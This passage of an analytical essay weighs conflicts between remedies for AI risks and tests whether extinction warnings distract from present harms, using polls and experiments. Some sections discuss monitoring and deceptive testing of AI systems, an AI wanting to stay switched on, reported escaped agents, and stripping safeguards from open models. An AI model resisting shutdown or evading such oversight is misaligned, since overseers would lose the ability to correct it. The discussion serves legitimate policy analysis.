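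The AI Futures Project also objects to Narayanan and Kapoor's description of catastrophic misalignment, meaning disaster from a system that acts against its makers' intentions, as a "speculative" risk. Narayanan and Kapoor use the word because research might yet show that the true risk is zero, which they don't think is the case for nuclear war. The AI Futures Project answers that forecasts of nuclear war are uncertain too. On Metaculus, a forecasting site, the middle half of estimates of the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16 to 40 per cent. The group also points out that in early March 2020 some people thought a global Covid-19 pandemic was too uncertain to worry about, because it depended on unproven assumptions about how the virus would spread outside China.

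The Covid comparison is a good answer to anyone who ignores a risk because it is uncertain, but a weaker answer to the claim that restrictions would raise other risks. The comparison with spies gives a reason to think that resilience would fail against a superintelligence, but no reason to think that nonproliferation would succeed, so both remedies might fail.

New evidence has made the faster forecast more plausible. The most important is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with the research probably caused most of the speed-up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, calculates that this is several months ahead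 of the AI Futures Project's best-known scenario, in which AI research is largely automated in 2027.

Narayanan and Kapoor had said that faster research wouldn't undermine their view of the economy, because businesses would still need decades to reorganise. Their case for resilience is more vulnerable to faster progress. As they acknowledge in the follow-up, an attacker can use a new model without waiting for an organisation to adopt it. A hospital's security staff may have to wait for approval, money and training. Faster progress could therefore lengthen the period in which attackers have the advantage, making resilience more necessary and harder to build. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) also conceded that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions.

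The two groups agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they jointly wrote that AI able to do virtually everything people do would not be a normal technology if it arrived within a decade. They also agreed that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and that independent auditors should examine the most advanced ones. Their remaining disagreements are mostly about measures that one group considers protective and the other considers dangerous.

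### Open-weight models

When a company publishes a model's trained parameters, anyone can download, run and modify the model. This lowers the risk of concentrated power, because users no longer depend on a few companies that could raise prices or cut them off. Customers can also keep their data on their own machines, and independent researchers can study the model closely. But misuse becomes easier, and loss of control becomes more likely if the model is capable enough. A company that hosts its own model can refuse requests, watch for abuse and shut the model down, but it can't do this with copies that others have downloaded.

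American companies' use of Chinese models shows both sides of this. In November 2026 the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and a second House committee reported on a seven-month investigation led by their Republican chairmen. The committees found that businesses were choosing Chinese open-weight models because these were cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the leading American systems. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb used customised Chinese models to help handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. The committees accepted that running the models on servers in the United States, as Airbnb did, substantially reduces the risk of sending user data directly to China.

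The committees still worried about dependence. DoorDash, a food delivery company, estimated that replacing one such model would take six months. Some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its best models. An open-weight model gives some protection because a company can keep running the copy it has, but the company would need another supplier when that copy became outdated.

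Their evidence about cyberattacks is more alarming. In September 2026 an American developer reported that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, a Chinese company, could build complete tools on its own for breaking into computers. It did so about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The committees estimated that removing the safeguards from Zhipu's model would cost a few thousand dollars. They also cited public reports that an attacker had used a Chinese hacking tool powered by an open-weight model to break into several large South Korean banks.

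Five months is consistent with Kapoor and Narayanan's claim that restrictions gain little time, but it also leaves defenders little time. They draw hope from earlier automated tools for finding software flaws, which were free to everyone and far better than unaided people at some of this work. Defenders gained more from these tools than attackers did because they had deeper access to their own systems. Current AI may follow the same pattern, but a tool that builds the whole attack requires less skill from the attacker than one that only finds the flaw.

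Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the committees' recommendations include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open-weight models as an alternative. In the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), the chairmen said they had examined whether American policy does enough to keep companies from having to choose between expensive or proprietary American models and cheap Chinese ones.

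Those measures would reduce dependence on China without handing the whole market to a few American companies. They would do much less about misuse, because criminals don't need federal contracts and could strip the safeguards from an American open-weight model too.

A staged release could reduce the conflict. The developer would first give the model to people who protect important software, let them repair the flaws it finds, and publish the parameters some months later. This would keep most of the benefits of openness. It would help less against biological weapons, because people's vulnerability to disease can't be fixed in a few months. For that risk, a developer might have to leave some dangerous knowledge out of the model. Staging also works only if other developers wait, and neither the United States nor any single company can make Zhipu do so.

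### A few developers or many

A government could go further and confine the most advanced AI to one or two closely supervised projects. One argument for this is that fewer projects would mean fewer chances of losing control of a dangerous system. If each laboratory had a 2 per cent chance of doing so each year, independently of the others, the annual chance that at least one of ten laboratories would do so is about 18 per cent. A single project would also have no domestic rival to race against, so it could more easily delay a model that failed its tests.

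The countervailing risk is that the project's leaders, or the officials who supervise them, become too powerful for anyone to challenge. The danger grows if AI can replace soldiers and police, who might otherwise refuse orders, as Kulveit and colleagues noted.

Centralising might not even reduce the risk of loss of control. If two or three models do most of a country's work, a flaw in one appears everywhere at once. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor compare this with the computer worms of the 2000s, which spread widely because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows. They add that only researchers at the few permitted companies would have the access that safety research needs. The 18 per cent in the example might also consist largely of failures that other laboratories could help to contain. With only one laboratory, failures could be less frequent but more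 severe, because there would be no other AI of comparable strength to help contain them.

Power can also accumulate in the government that grants the licences. Kapoor and Narayanan object in particular to measures that restrict companies before any harm has occurred, put the burden on toolmakers instead of criminals, or bypass the legislature. They regard the American government's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk as a concerning example of such control. They recall that in the 1990s, officials who feared crime restricted exports of encryption software and started a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations undid the restrictions, and encryption became the foundation of online banking. Encryption is an imperfect comparison for AI, though, because it mainly protects people and can't act by itself.

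Better design could separate building the system from deciding how to use it. A single project might answer to several governments, or to a legislature and a court as well as the executive, and need more than one of them to agree to any important use. Outside auditors could check that the system followed published rules and not secret instructions from its owners. These measures would reduce the danger but not remove it, because people who control a decisive technology may be able to intimidate whoever is supposed to restrain them. Shared control also slows decisions, which could matter if a rival country were close behind.

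### Publishing evidence about safety

Outsiders can't judge whether a company is taking dangerous risks unless they see its evidence. Publishing that evidence reduces the chance that a company will hide a problem or gain great power unnoticed. But evidence about how fast AI is improving often contains clues about how the company achieved the improvement. Competitors could use those clues to catch up, leaving everyone less time for safety work.

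METR's assessment of Anthropic is an unusually clear example of this conflict. Anthropic gave METR extensive private data but kept the right to remove non-public information from the published version. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying its aim was "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was still free to publish its highest-level conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and describe which important evidence was missing.

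Anthropic's reason is credible, because a detailed account of how AI speeds up research would interest any competitor. But a company that didn't care about a dangerous race would remove the same pages to protect its profits, so readers can't infer the motive from the redactions. According to METR, much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and neither its researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to put it together. Other experts would be most useful when the evidence is this unclear.

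In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold for automated research. Because of the missing evidence, readers have to rely largely on METR's word when assessing that disagreement.

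Much of this conflict comes from treating publication as all or nothing. A company could publish how much faster its research is going but withhold the methods behind the speedup. Government scientists and a second evaluator could read the full evidence in confidence, and an independent referee could rule on each redaction. The company could release the rest once competitors had discovered the methods themselves. The Asterisk article already records agreement that rapid progress in secret would be dangerous, and that information about capability trends, safety techniques and incidents should reach the public quickly.

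Some tension would remain even then. Competitors who learn only that AI has doubled the pace of improvement still learn that the approach works and is worth more money, and no wording would prevent this. Publishing the figure may still be right, since governments can't prepare for something they don't know about.

### Restraining AI systems that might have interests

Long, Sebo and Sims (2025), in *Is There a Tension between AI Safety and AI Welfare?*, consider the risk that safety measures could pose to AI systems themselves. Safety researchers confine systems, monitor them, deceive them in tests, alter what they want and shut them down. Doing these things to a person would require a very strong justification. If some AI systems can suffer or have other interests that matter morally, measures that protect people might wrong those systems. Long, Sebo and Sims conclude that the tension between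 AI safety and AI welfare is moderately strong.

How the remedies conflict depends on the measure. To find out whether a system would misbehave if it thought nobody was watching, researchers may have to mislead it about its situation, perhaps thousands of times. Retraining a system to accept correction might override preferences it already has. Conversely, a system with a right to privacy or to refuse shutdown would be much harder to correct if its goals turned out to be dangerous.

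Unlike in the first three cases, nobody knows whether the second risk exists here. The answer depends partly on what consciousness is and partly on which beings deserve moral concern, so more data about accidents wouldn't settle it. This uncertainty isn't a reason to drop the restraints, which guard against a danger to every person alive. But developers may run millions of copies of a system, so even a small chance that each one has interests could add up to a serious wrong.

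Long, Sebo and Sims call for measures that serve both aims where possible. Interpretability research, for example, might give evidence of distress inside a system as well as of deception. Developers could store a retired model's parameters instead of deleting them, which costs little and keeps the decision reversible. They could also avoid tests that cause apparent distress when a milder test would reveal as much. None of these measures would resolve the conflict over a system that wanted to stay switched on and that its operators had good reason to fear.

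### Defences that interfere inside a model

Engineers face a smaller, more measurable version of the problem when they defend a single model. *Unintended Interactions among Machine Learning Defenses and Risks* (Duddu, Szyller and Asokan, 2024) surveys research on how protecting a model against one risk changes its exposure to others. One well-studied conflict is between security and privacy.

An attacker can make an image classifier fail by changing a picture so slightly that a person wouldn't notice. In adversarial training, engineers defend the model by training it on the worst such changes. If θ stands for the model's parameters, x for an image, y for its correct label and L for the size of the model's error, they choose θ to minimise

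average over training images of [ the largest value of L(θ, x + δ, y) for any change δ no bigger than ε ]

Here ε is the largest change the defence covers. The model must now give the right answer throughout a small region around each training image. To do so, it often fits those images more closely, and then behaves differently on images it wasn't trained on.

That difference helps someone carry out a membership inference attack, an attempt to discover whether a particular record was in the training data. Suppose a defended model correctly labels altered copies of 96 per cent of its training images but only 50 per cent of new ones. An attacker guesses that an image was in the training data whenever the model labels its altered copy correctly. If half the images were in the data, the guess is right 73 per cent of the time. Now suppose an ordinary model correctly labels all its unaltered training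 images and 95 per cent of unaltered new ones. The same method is then right only 52.5 per cent of the time, little better than chance. If the images are scans from a cancer clinic, a correct guess could reveal that someone was a patient there.

Privacy defences can also have side effects. Differential privacy limits how much any one record can influence a model, usually by capping its effect and adding random noise during training. This makes it harder to infer whether a particular record was in the training data. But the model also learns less about groups with few records, so its accuracy may fall most for minorities. Security, privacy and fairness all belong to the present-harms agenda, so conflicts between remedies would arise even if nobody worried about extinction.

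Duddu and his co-authors conjecture that these interactions arise from overfitting, where a model fits its training data much better than new data, and from memorisation of individual records. They used the idea to predict two interactions that nobody had studied, and their experiments supported both predictions. If the explanation is right, engineers could ease some conflicts by reducing overfitting, for instance with more training data. Engineers can also train a model with and without a defence and measure what changes, but governments can't run a similar experiment to compare having one AI laboratory with having ten.

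The table below gives the likely direction of each effect, not its size. "Unclear" means either that mechanisms pull in opposite directions or that nobody has established the effect. Narayanan and Kapoor would dispute the first entry for open weights, since wide access also helps defenders. Restraints on AI systems have an unclear effect on concentrated power because a system that reliably obeys also strengthens whoever gives the orders.

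| Measure | Misuse | Loss of control | Concentrated power | Another risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing a powerful model's weights | Higher | Higher | Lower | Loss of users' privacy: lower |
| Limiting advanced AI to a few developers | Lower | Unclear | Higher | One flaw affecting many services: higher |
| Publishing full evidence on AI-assisted research | Unclear | Unclear | Lower | A faster race between developers: higher |
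| Confining and monitoring AI systems | Lower | Lower | Unclear | Mistreatment of AI systems: higher, if they have interests |
| Adversarial training | Lower | Unclear | Unclear | Leaks about training data: higher |
| Screening orders for synthetic DNA | Lower | Unclear | Unclear | Loss of customers' privacy: unclear |

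## Whether attention to one risk reduces attention to another

The distraction argument, unlike the argument that remedies conflict, depends on people having limited time and concern, so that attending to extinction leaves less of both for bias or fraud. Researchers have studied this competition for decades, mostly among issues such as war, recession and climate change. They have found that issues often compete for attention, but that worry is much less limited and news about one issue sometimes raises concern about another.

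### A limited public agenda

The limits on attention are easiest to see in the news. Zhu (1992) set out a zero-sum theory of public issues in *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction*. At the time, an American network's evening news lasted about 22 minutes and had room for 12 to 15 stories, and the front page of *The New York Times* usually carried seven or eight. Cable channels and newsletters were adding space, but Zhu doubted that the public would follow more issues, because people had no more time or concentration than before. Even when surveys let people name as many important issues as they liked, the average was four or five at most.

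Zhu turned this into an equation for the share of the public that names an issue as the country's most important problem. For an issue A with one rival B, it says:

change in A's share = b × (news about A × B's share) − c × (news about B × A's share)

The news and the shares on the right are from the previous week. The first term is recruitment, in which news about A attracts people who were concerned about B. The second is defection, in which news about B draws people away from A. The constants b and c measure how strongly people respond. If 20 per cent of the public name the budget deficit and 30 per cent name a war, there are ten stories about the deficit and five about the war, and both constants are 0.01, then the deficit gains 3 percentage points through recruitment and loses 1 through defection. Its share rises to 22 per cent. With more than two issues, the model adds together the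 terms for each rival.

Zhu tested the model on the federal deficit, the Gulf War and the recession over 48 weeks in 1990 and 1991, using national polls, the front page of *The New York Times* and three networks' evening news. The deficit and the war competed for public attention, as the model predicted. War stories drew attention away from the deficit after Iraq invaded Kuwait and again as fighting approached, and deficit stories drew attention away from the war when the federal government shut down in October 1990. The two effects were about equally strong.

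By contrast, news about the deficit or the war made people more concerned about the recession, probably because reporters covering those stories often speculated about damage to the economy. Zhu calls this "one-way attraction" because news about the recession did not make people more concerned about the deficit or the war.

Zhu still considers competition the norm because four of the six relationships ran in the predicted direction, but two of those four were too weak to distinguish from zero. Zhu also had only sixteen polls and estimated public opinion in the weeks between them by drawing straight lines from one poll to the next. The three issues accounted for only 40 per cent of the public's answers.

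Under this theory, AI extinction risk and AI bias might compete for attention, as the deficit and the war did. Or bias might resemble the recession, if a story about uncontrollable AI makes readers think about the software that screens their job applications. Attention to one subject seems more likely to increase attention to another when the two are related. Zhu cites a study of news about AIDS, cancer and sexually transmitted diseases, in which coverage of one disease either had no effect on coverage of the others or increased it.

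Peng and Zhu (2022), in *Competition, Cooperation, and Coexistence*, examined a much longer period, using Gallup polls from 1958 to 2020 that asked Americans to name the most important problem. They found that issues essentially competed for public attention and that the balance between competition and cooperation had not changed. Issues of material security, such as inflation, were more likely to compete, while issues tied to "postmaterialist" values, such as civil rights, were more likely to rise together. Among AI risks, job loss is a material issue and discrimination is closer to a postmaterialist one. Extinction is hard to classify because it threatens everyone's physical security, yet many people who campaign about it are thinking of future generations.

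The "most important problem" question also exaggerates competition between issues. Pollsters often accept only one or two answers, so naming a new problem usually means dropping an old one. Someone who used to say "crime" and now says "AI" may be as worried about crime as before.

### Attention can fall while worry holds

Psychologists separate two hypotheses. The "finite pool of attention" hypothesis is that people who pay more attention to one threat pay less to others. The "finite pool of worry" hypothesis is that emotional capacity is limited too, so people who become more worried about one threat become less worried about others. The distraction argument could rest on either. Limited attention could leave a minister with no time for a meeting about biased software, and a limited capacity for worry could lead a reader to stop caring about it.

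Covid-19 let researchers test the two hypotheses separately because it became a major new worry within weeks. *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) tracked attention and worry in the United States, Italy and China. A 2020 poster from the same project, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?*, lists the data as about 20,000 survey responses, 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles, with daily records from six cities between December 2019 and August 2020.

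As attention to Covid-19 rose, attention to climate change fell but worry about it did not. People who became more worried about Covid-19 tended to become more worried about climate change too. Those who worried more about the virus were also more likely to support climate policies, whichever party they favoured. Discussion of unemployment and the economy grew along with discussion of the virus, much as news about the Gulf War had increased attention to the recession.

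A British survey gave a similar result. For *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19*, Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) questioned the same 1,858 UK residents in April 2019 and June 2020, three months into a lockdown. On three of four measures, people considered climate change as serious as before. On the fourth, its seriousness for "you and your family", the average fell by only 0.10 on a five-point scale. Asked which was the bigger threat to the world's future, 55 per cent chose climate change and 33 per cent Covid-19. Yet people in the UK mentioned climate much less on Twitter. Among tweets with an identifiable UK location, the share containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145 per cent in the year before the pandemic took hold to 0.064 per cent over the next six months.

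Oleg Smirnov and Pei-Hsun Hsieh reached a different conclusion in *COVID-19, climate change, and the finite pool of worry* (2022). They analysed nearly 19 million tweets and found fewer about climate change on days with more Covid-19 cases and deaths. Stony Brook Medicine's *Study Shows Pandemic Led to Less Public Concern About Climate Change* (2022) reports that the yearly total fell from about 8 million in 2019 to 5.6 million in 2020 and 5.3 million in 2021, although Twitter had more users by then. The remaining climate tweets also expressed less fear and anger when cases rose. Smirnov and Hsieh took this as support for a finite pool of worry, since a loss of attention alone would reduce the number of tweets without changing their tone.

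The change of tone is the best evidence for their view, but it has another possible explanation. If the most anxious users switched to tweeting about the virus, the remaining climate tweets would sound calmer even if nobody had become less worried. Surveys that follow the same people avoid this problem, so they are better evidence about worry. A follow-up with nearly 24 million tweets, *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets during COVID-19* (2025), again found less fear and anxiety during surges of the virus, but the effect weakened in each of the two years after 2020. It also acknowledges that surveys seem to support the finite pool of attention.

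The evidence that attention shifts from one risk to another is much stronger. *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change* (Spisak, State and colleagues, 2022) examined every link that Americans shared on Facebook between August 2019 and December 2020. Sharing of climate content fell by 80 per cent as Covid-19 spread in spring 2020. It recovered briefly during that autumn's record wildfires and then fell again.

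Worry may not always be so stable. Evensen and colleagues cite earlier studies which found that the 2008 recession did reduce concern about climate change, and they suggest that climate change may since have become a "permanent member" of many people's pool of worry. By 2020, most people had known about climate change for decades, whereas many had barely heard of algorithmic discrimination when the extinction warnings began in 2023. Concern about AI's present harms might therefore have been easier to displace, so whether the warnings displaced it needs to be studied directly.

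### What extinction headlines did to readers

The best evidence comes from three experiments in Hoes and Gilardi (2025), *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Arvind Narayanan was discussing these experiments when he said he had been wrong about the distraction argument. Hoes and Gilardi ran them in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. They registered their hypotheses before collecting the data, which makes it harder to choose a convenient result afterwards.

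Hoes and Gilardi assigned participants to one of four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read five about immediate harms, a third read five about benefits, and the control group read nothing. To keep the style constant, they had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of *The New York Times*. Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. They judged whether AI was capable of causing each outcome, how likely it was within ten years, and how significant its impact would be.

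The table shows the effects of the extinction headlines. P is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three studies, enough for a few to look significant by chance, so they also calculated P values adjusted for the number of tests.

| What participants rated | Study and scale | Change | Adjusted P |
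|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Below 0.005 |
| | Third, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.005 |
| | Third, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
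| Impact of immediate harm | Second, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines led readers to think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe. Six of the seven ratings for immediate harm also rose, although only one of the rises was statistically significant after adjustment. If people had a fixed amount of worry about AI, these ratings should have fallen.

The exception is the perceived impact of immediate harm in the second study. It fell by 0.42 points, and the adjusted P was just above the usual threshold of 0.05. People who believe in distraction would expect this fall, because it suggests that bias looked smaller next to extinction. The effect didn't appear in the third study, which Hoes and Gilardi designed partly to check the first two. Its unadjusted P of 0.45 implies a plausible range of roughly −0.2 to +0.4 points, so a small fall remains possible.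 The simple average of the second and third studies is a fall of about 0.15 points on a ten-point scale.

Participants also rated the impact of existential risks about the same as that of immediate risks, which is odd because an existential catastrophe would by definition be far worse. Perhaps they gave high scores to anything serious, or found extinction too unreal to rate properly. Either way, the impact scale is a poor test of whether bias seems trivial compared with human extinction.

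In *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, Zvi Mowshowitz treats the distraction claim as refuted. He adds that Hoes had publicly called the fear of extinction "sci-fi doom", so any bias she had probably ran against the result. That is a fair reason to trust the finding, but only for what the experiments tested. Hoes was more careful, saying in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" at the expense of alertness to present problems.

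People answered the questions soon after reading five headlines, which takes a minute or two. Years of such headlines could have a different effect. They could make readers tired of AI altogether, or persuade them that bias is a minor issue for specialists. They could also make the small rises in the table larger.

Participants rated how serious they thought each harm was without having to give anything up, so they could rate every harm at ten. A newspaper editor with one space left on the page, or an official with one free afternoon, has to choose. The experiment also gave the extinction group headlines that the control group did without, whereas in a newspaper an extinction story takes the place of another story. The design therefore tests the finite pool of worry but provides almost no evidence about the finite pool of attention, which has better support in the Covid-19 studies. *Anthropomorphism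 in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, similarly concludes that the finding counts against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention.

Hoes and Gilardi's article also discusses only whether reading about existential risk distracts people from immediate harms. It charts the existential risk ratings of a group that read about immediate harms beside those of the other groups, but doesn't discuss whether the headlines changed those ratings. That comparison bears on the claim by Blake Richards and his co-authors in Noema that attention to extinction distracts from present harms but not the other way around.

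### Searches and followers in 2023

Google searches are a closer measure of attention than survey answers. Search data from January 2022 to late 2023 cover the months when extinction from AI first became front-page news. In a simple statistical model of these data, general interest in AI affects both interest in extinction and interest in a particular present harm or campaigner. Interest in extinction may also directly affect interest in that harm or campaigner.

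When interest in extinction rises by one standard deviation, a measure of its normal variation, searches for copyright fall by an estimated 0.3 standard deviations, with a plausible range of 0.1 to 0.4. Searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, an organisation that campaigns against biased AI, rise by an estimated 0.3, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5. A rise of 0.3 would move a typical week to about the 62nd percentile, so neither effect is large. Most of the other effects can't be distinguished from zero.

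Both numbers could easily be wrong, because the model assumes that nothing else influenced both kinds of interest at once, and many things did. Artists and authors sued AI companies on dates that had nothing to do with extinction. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, published a book in autumn 2023, just as the British government's AI summit put extinction back in the news. The book would have prompted searches anyway, but in the model some of them would count as an effect of interest in extinction. Swoboda and colleagues similarly suspected that ChatGPT had increased investment and fear at the same time.

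The model may also not be very sensitive. Interest in extinction should increase searches for the best-known people who warn about it, but the estimated effects are only 0.1 for Nick Bostrom and 0.3 for Stuart Russell, and the effect for the safety researcher Paul Christiano is slightly negative. If the model has trouble detecting a connection this obvious, it could also miss a modest distraction effect.

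On Twitter, critics known for their work on present harms gained followers at least as fast during and after the wave of extinction stories in spring 2023 as before. Narayanan, Emily Bender and Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, each had a sudden jump in followers, probably because journalists covering the warnings wanted someone to dispute them. If so, extinction stories brought an audience to the people who objected to them. But followers who came for an argument about extinction may not have stayed to read about biased software, and the critics might prefer to be known for their own research.

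### Which warnings people would act on

Messages about extinction did badly in October 2025 when they competed directly with other messages about AI, which suggests that extinction is not so gripping that it drives out everything else. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. The survey tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered fifteen questions, each time picking the most and the least compelling of four randomly chosen messages.

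Messages about jobs scored highest, and those about children also did well. Messages about existential risk scored lowest overall, and lowest or second lowest in most demographic groups. Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with dangers unconnected to their own lives.

Google searches show a similar pattern. Trippenbach and colleagues report that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the pause letter, the extinction statement and the British summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported on teenagers who had died by suicide after long conversations with chatbots. News of a present harm seems to have raised public interest in regulating AI more than two years of warnings about extinction did.

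Some writers who fear extinction and want strict rules to prevent it advise campaigning on jobs and children, in the hope that public pressure will lead to rules that also reduce the larger risk. This reverses the usual complaint that concern about future risks draws attention away from present harms, since people worried about the future would be campaigning on present harms because those get more attention. Campaigners on present harms might welcome the help, or might suspect that their new allies will lose interest once a law on advanced AI has passed.

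However, the test doesn't measure whether hearing one warning weakens the effect of another. Participants had to choose between messages, so one message could score higher only if another scored lower, and the scores show which warnings people prefer. Participants also just said what would move them to act. The result is from a year before the events of September 2026, when the danger began to look less abstract.

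### Before and after September 2026

Polls allow a rough comparison over time, although pollsters rarely ask the same question before and after an event. In April 2023, just after the pause letter, YouGov (2023) found that 46 per cent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. In its November poll, after the extinction statement and the British summit, the figure was 43 per cent. If months of publicity didn't increase fear of extinction, that fear is unlikely to have displaced much other worry in 2023.

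According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, published in September 2026, the share of liberals with this worry has grown from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent. The share among conservatives barely changed, going from 45 to 44 per cent.

At the end of a month when Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and the escape of OpenAI's agents were in the news, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73 per cent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. If this concern had displaced everyday ones, the share who thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives should have fallen. It was 53 per cent, compared with 55 per cent in March, according to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026), but a two-point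 change is well within the normal error of a poll.

Fear about work had been growing before the alarm and seems to have continued. The table gives the available comparisons.

| Concern | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| AI will end the human race (liberals, YouGov) | 42% in 2023 | 61% in September 2026 |
| AI will end the human race (conservatives, YouGov) | 45% in 2023 | 44% in September 2026 |
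| AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac) | 55% in March 2026 | 53% in September 2026 |
| AI will reduce the number of jobs (Quinnipiac) | 56% in April 2025 | 70% in March 2026 |
| Technology could make my job obsolete (workers, Gallup) | 20% in 2025 | 27% in 2026 |

The figures for the number of jobs come from Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), and those for workers' own jobs come from *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026). Gallup published the latter on 15 September, so most of the rise in workers' fear of losing their own jobs probably came before the publicity about extinction.

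The same people often hold both kinds of concern. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 73 per cent feared for human survival and 53 per cent expected more harm than good in daily life, so at least 26 per cent must have held both views. An early 2026 survey about technology in general, YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, found that 41 per cent were concerned that a technology would end the human race and 84 per cent were concerned about misinformation. At least three in five of the first group must therefore also have been in the second.

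None of this proves that one worry causes the other. AI became much more capable between 2023 and 2026, which could have increased every kind of concern at once and masked some distraction from present harms. Gallup (2026) found that Americans, especially young adults, had become more negative about AI over the previous year, after two years of becoming more positive. Without the warnings about extinction, fear of job loss might have risen even more. But the polls do rule out a simple version of the distraction argument, in which the public forgets about present harms once it starts worrying about extinction.

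People also seem to rank the dangers much as they did in the experiments. In a Quinnipiac poll in September, when escaped agents were in the headlines, 52 per cent were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity and 33 per cent about AI agents doing harm on their own.

### Rivals for the same space

The warnings could also distract from problems unrelated to AI. Richards and his co-authors feared this too, and named climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and migration as more pressing problems that might lose attention. Research on public agendas makes this more plausible than a loss of concern about AI bias, because these problems compete with AI for front-page coverage, whereas bias and other AI risks share a subject.

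So far, AI hasn't displaced the public's largest concerns. In the five-country survey from June 2025 that Trippenbach and colleagues describe, people ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. At the end of October 2026, Saad (2026), in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, reported that American voters' top priorities were the economy, healthcare and the Iran war, even though nearly three-quarters of the public had told pollsters a month earlier that AI might threaten human survival. Smaller issues may have lost more attention. Hoes and Gilardi asked about the importance of other social problems, but their article doesn't report the results.

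Whether two AI risks compete for coverage probably depends on how narrow a space they share. Suppose stories about discriminatory software fill one in 200 places on a newspaper's front page. If each extinction story displaces another front-page story at random, it will displace one about discrimination once in 200 times on average. But suppose the newspaper has a single AI reporter, who writes four stories a week, half of them about present harms. Each extinction story then displaces half a story about present harms on average. If the newspaper responds to public interest by hiring a second AI reporter, present harms could end up with more coverage, with less space for some other department.

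Parliamentary hearings on AI and officials responsible for technology have limited time, so one AI risk can easily displace another from their agendas. Surveys of the public would not detect this.

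## Whether money and researchers move from one risk to another

Money and jobs are easier to count than attention, so their displacement should be easier to detect. The clearest sign would be a funder that cut its grants on discrimination to pay for work on extinction, or one research field that shrank as the other grew. Growth in both fields doesn't rule out displacement, since either might have grown faster without the other. Nobody has a record of what each donor and researcher would otherwise have done. But one can check whether the two fields draw on the same donors and researchers, and if they don't, neither can take much from the other.

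### Two sets of donors

Funders of work on present harms showed no sign of cutting their grants after the extinction warnings of spring 2023. That August the Ford Foundation, a major supporter of such work, gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, or about $440,000 a year, up from $114,000 a year under its previous grant, in 2021. Ford's support for the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Timnit Gebru founded, rose from about $330,000 a year to $550,000. On 1 November, as the British government's AI summit opened, ten American foundations pledged more than $200 million for work on present harms, though they didn't say over how many years.

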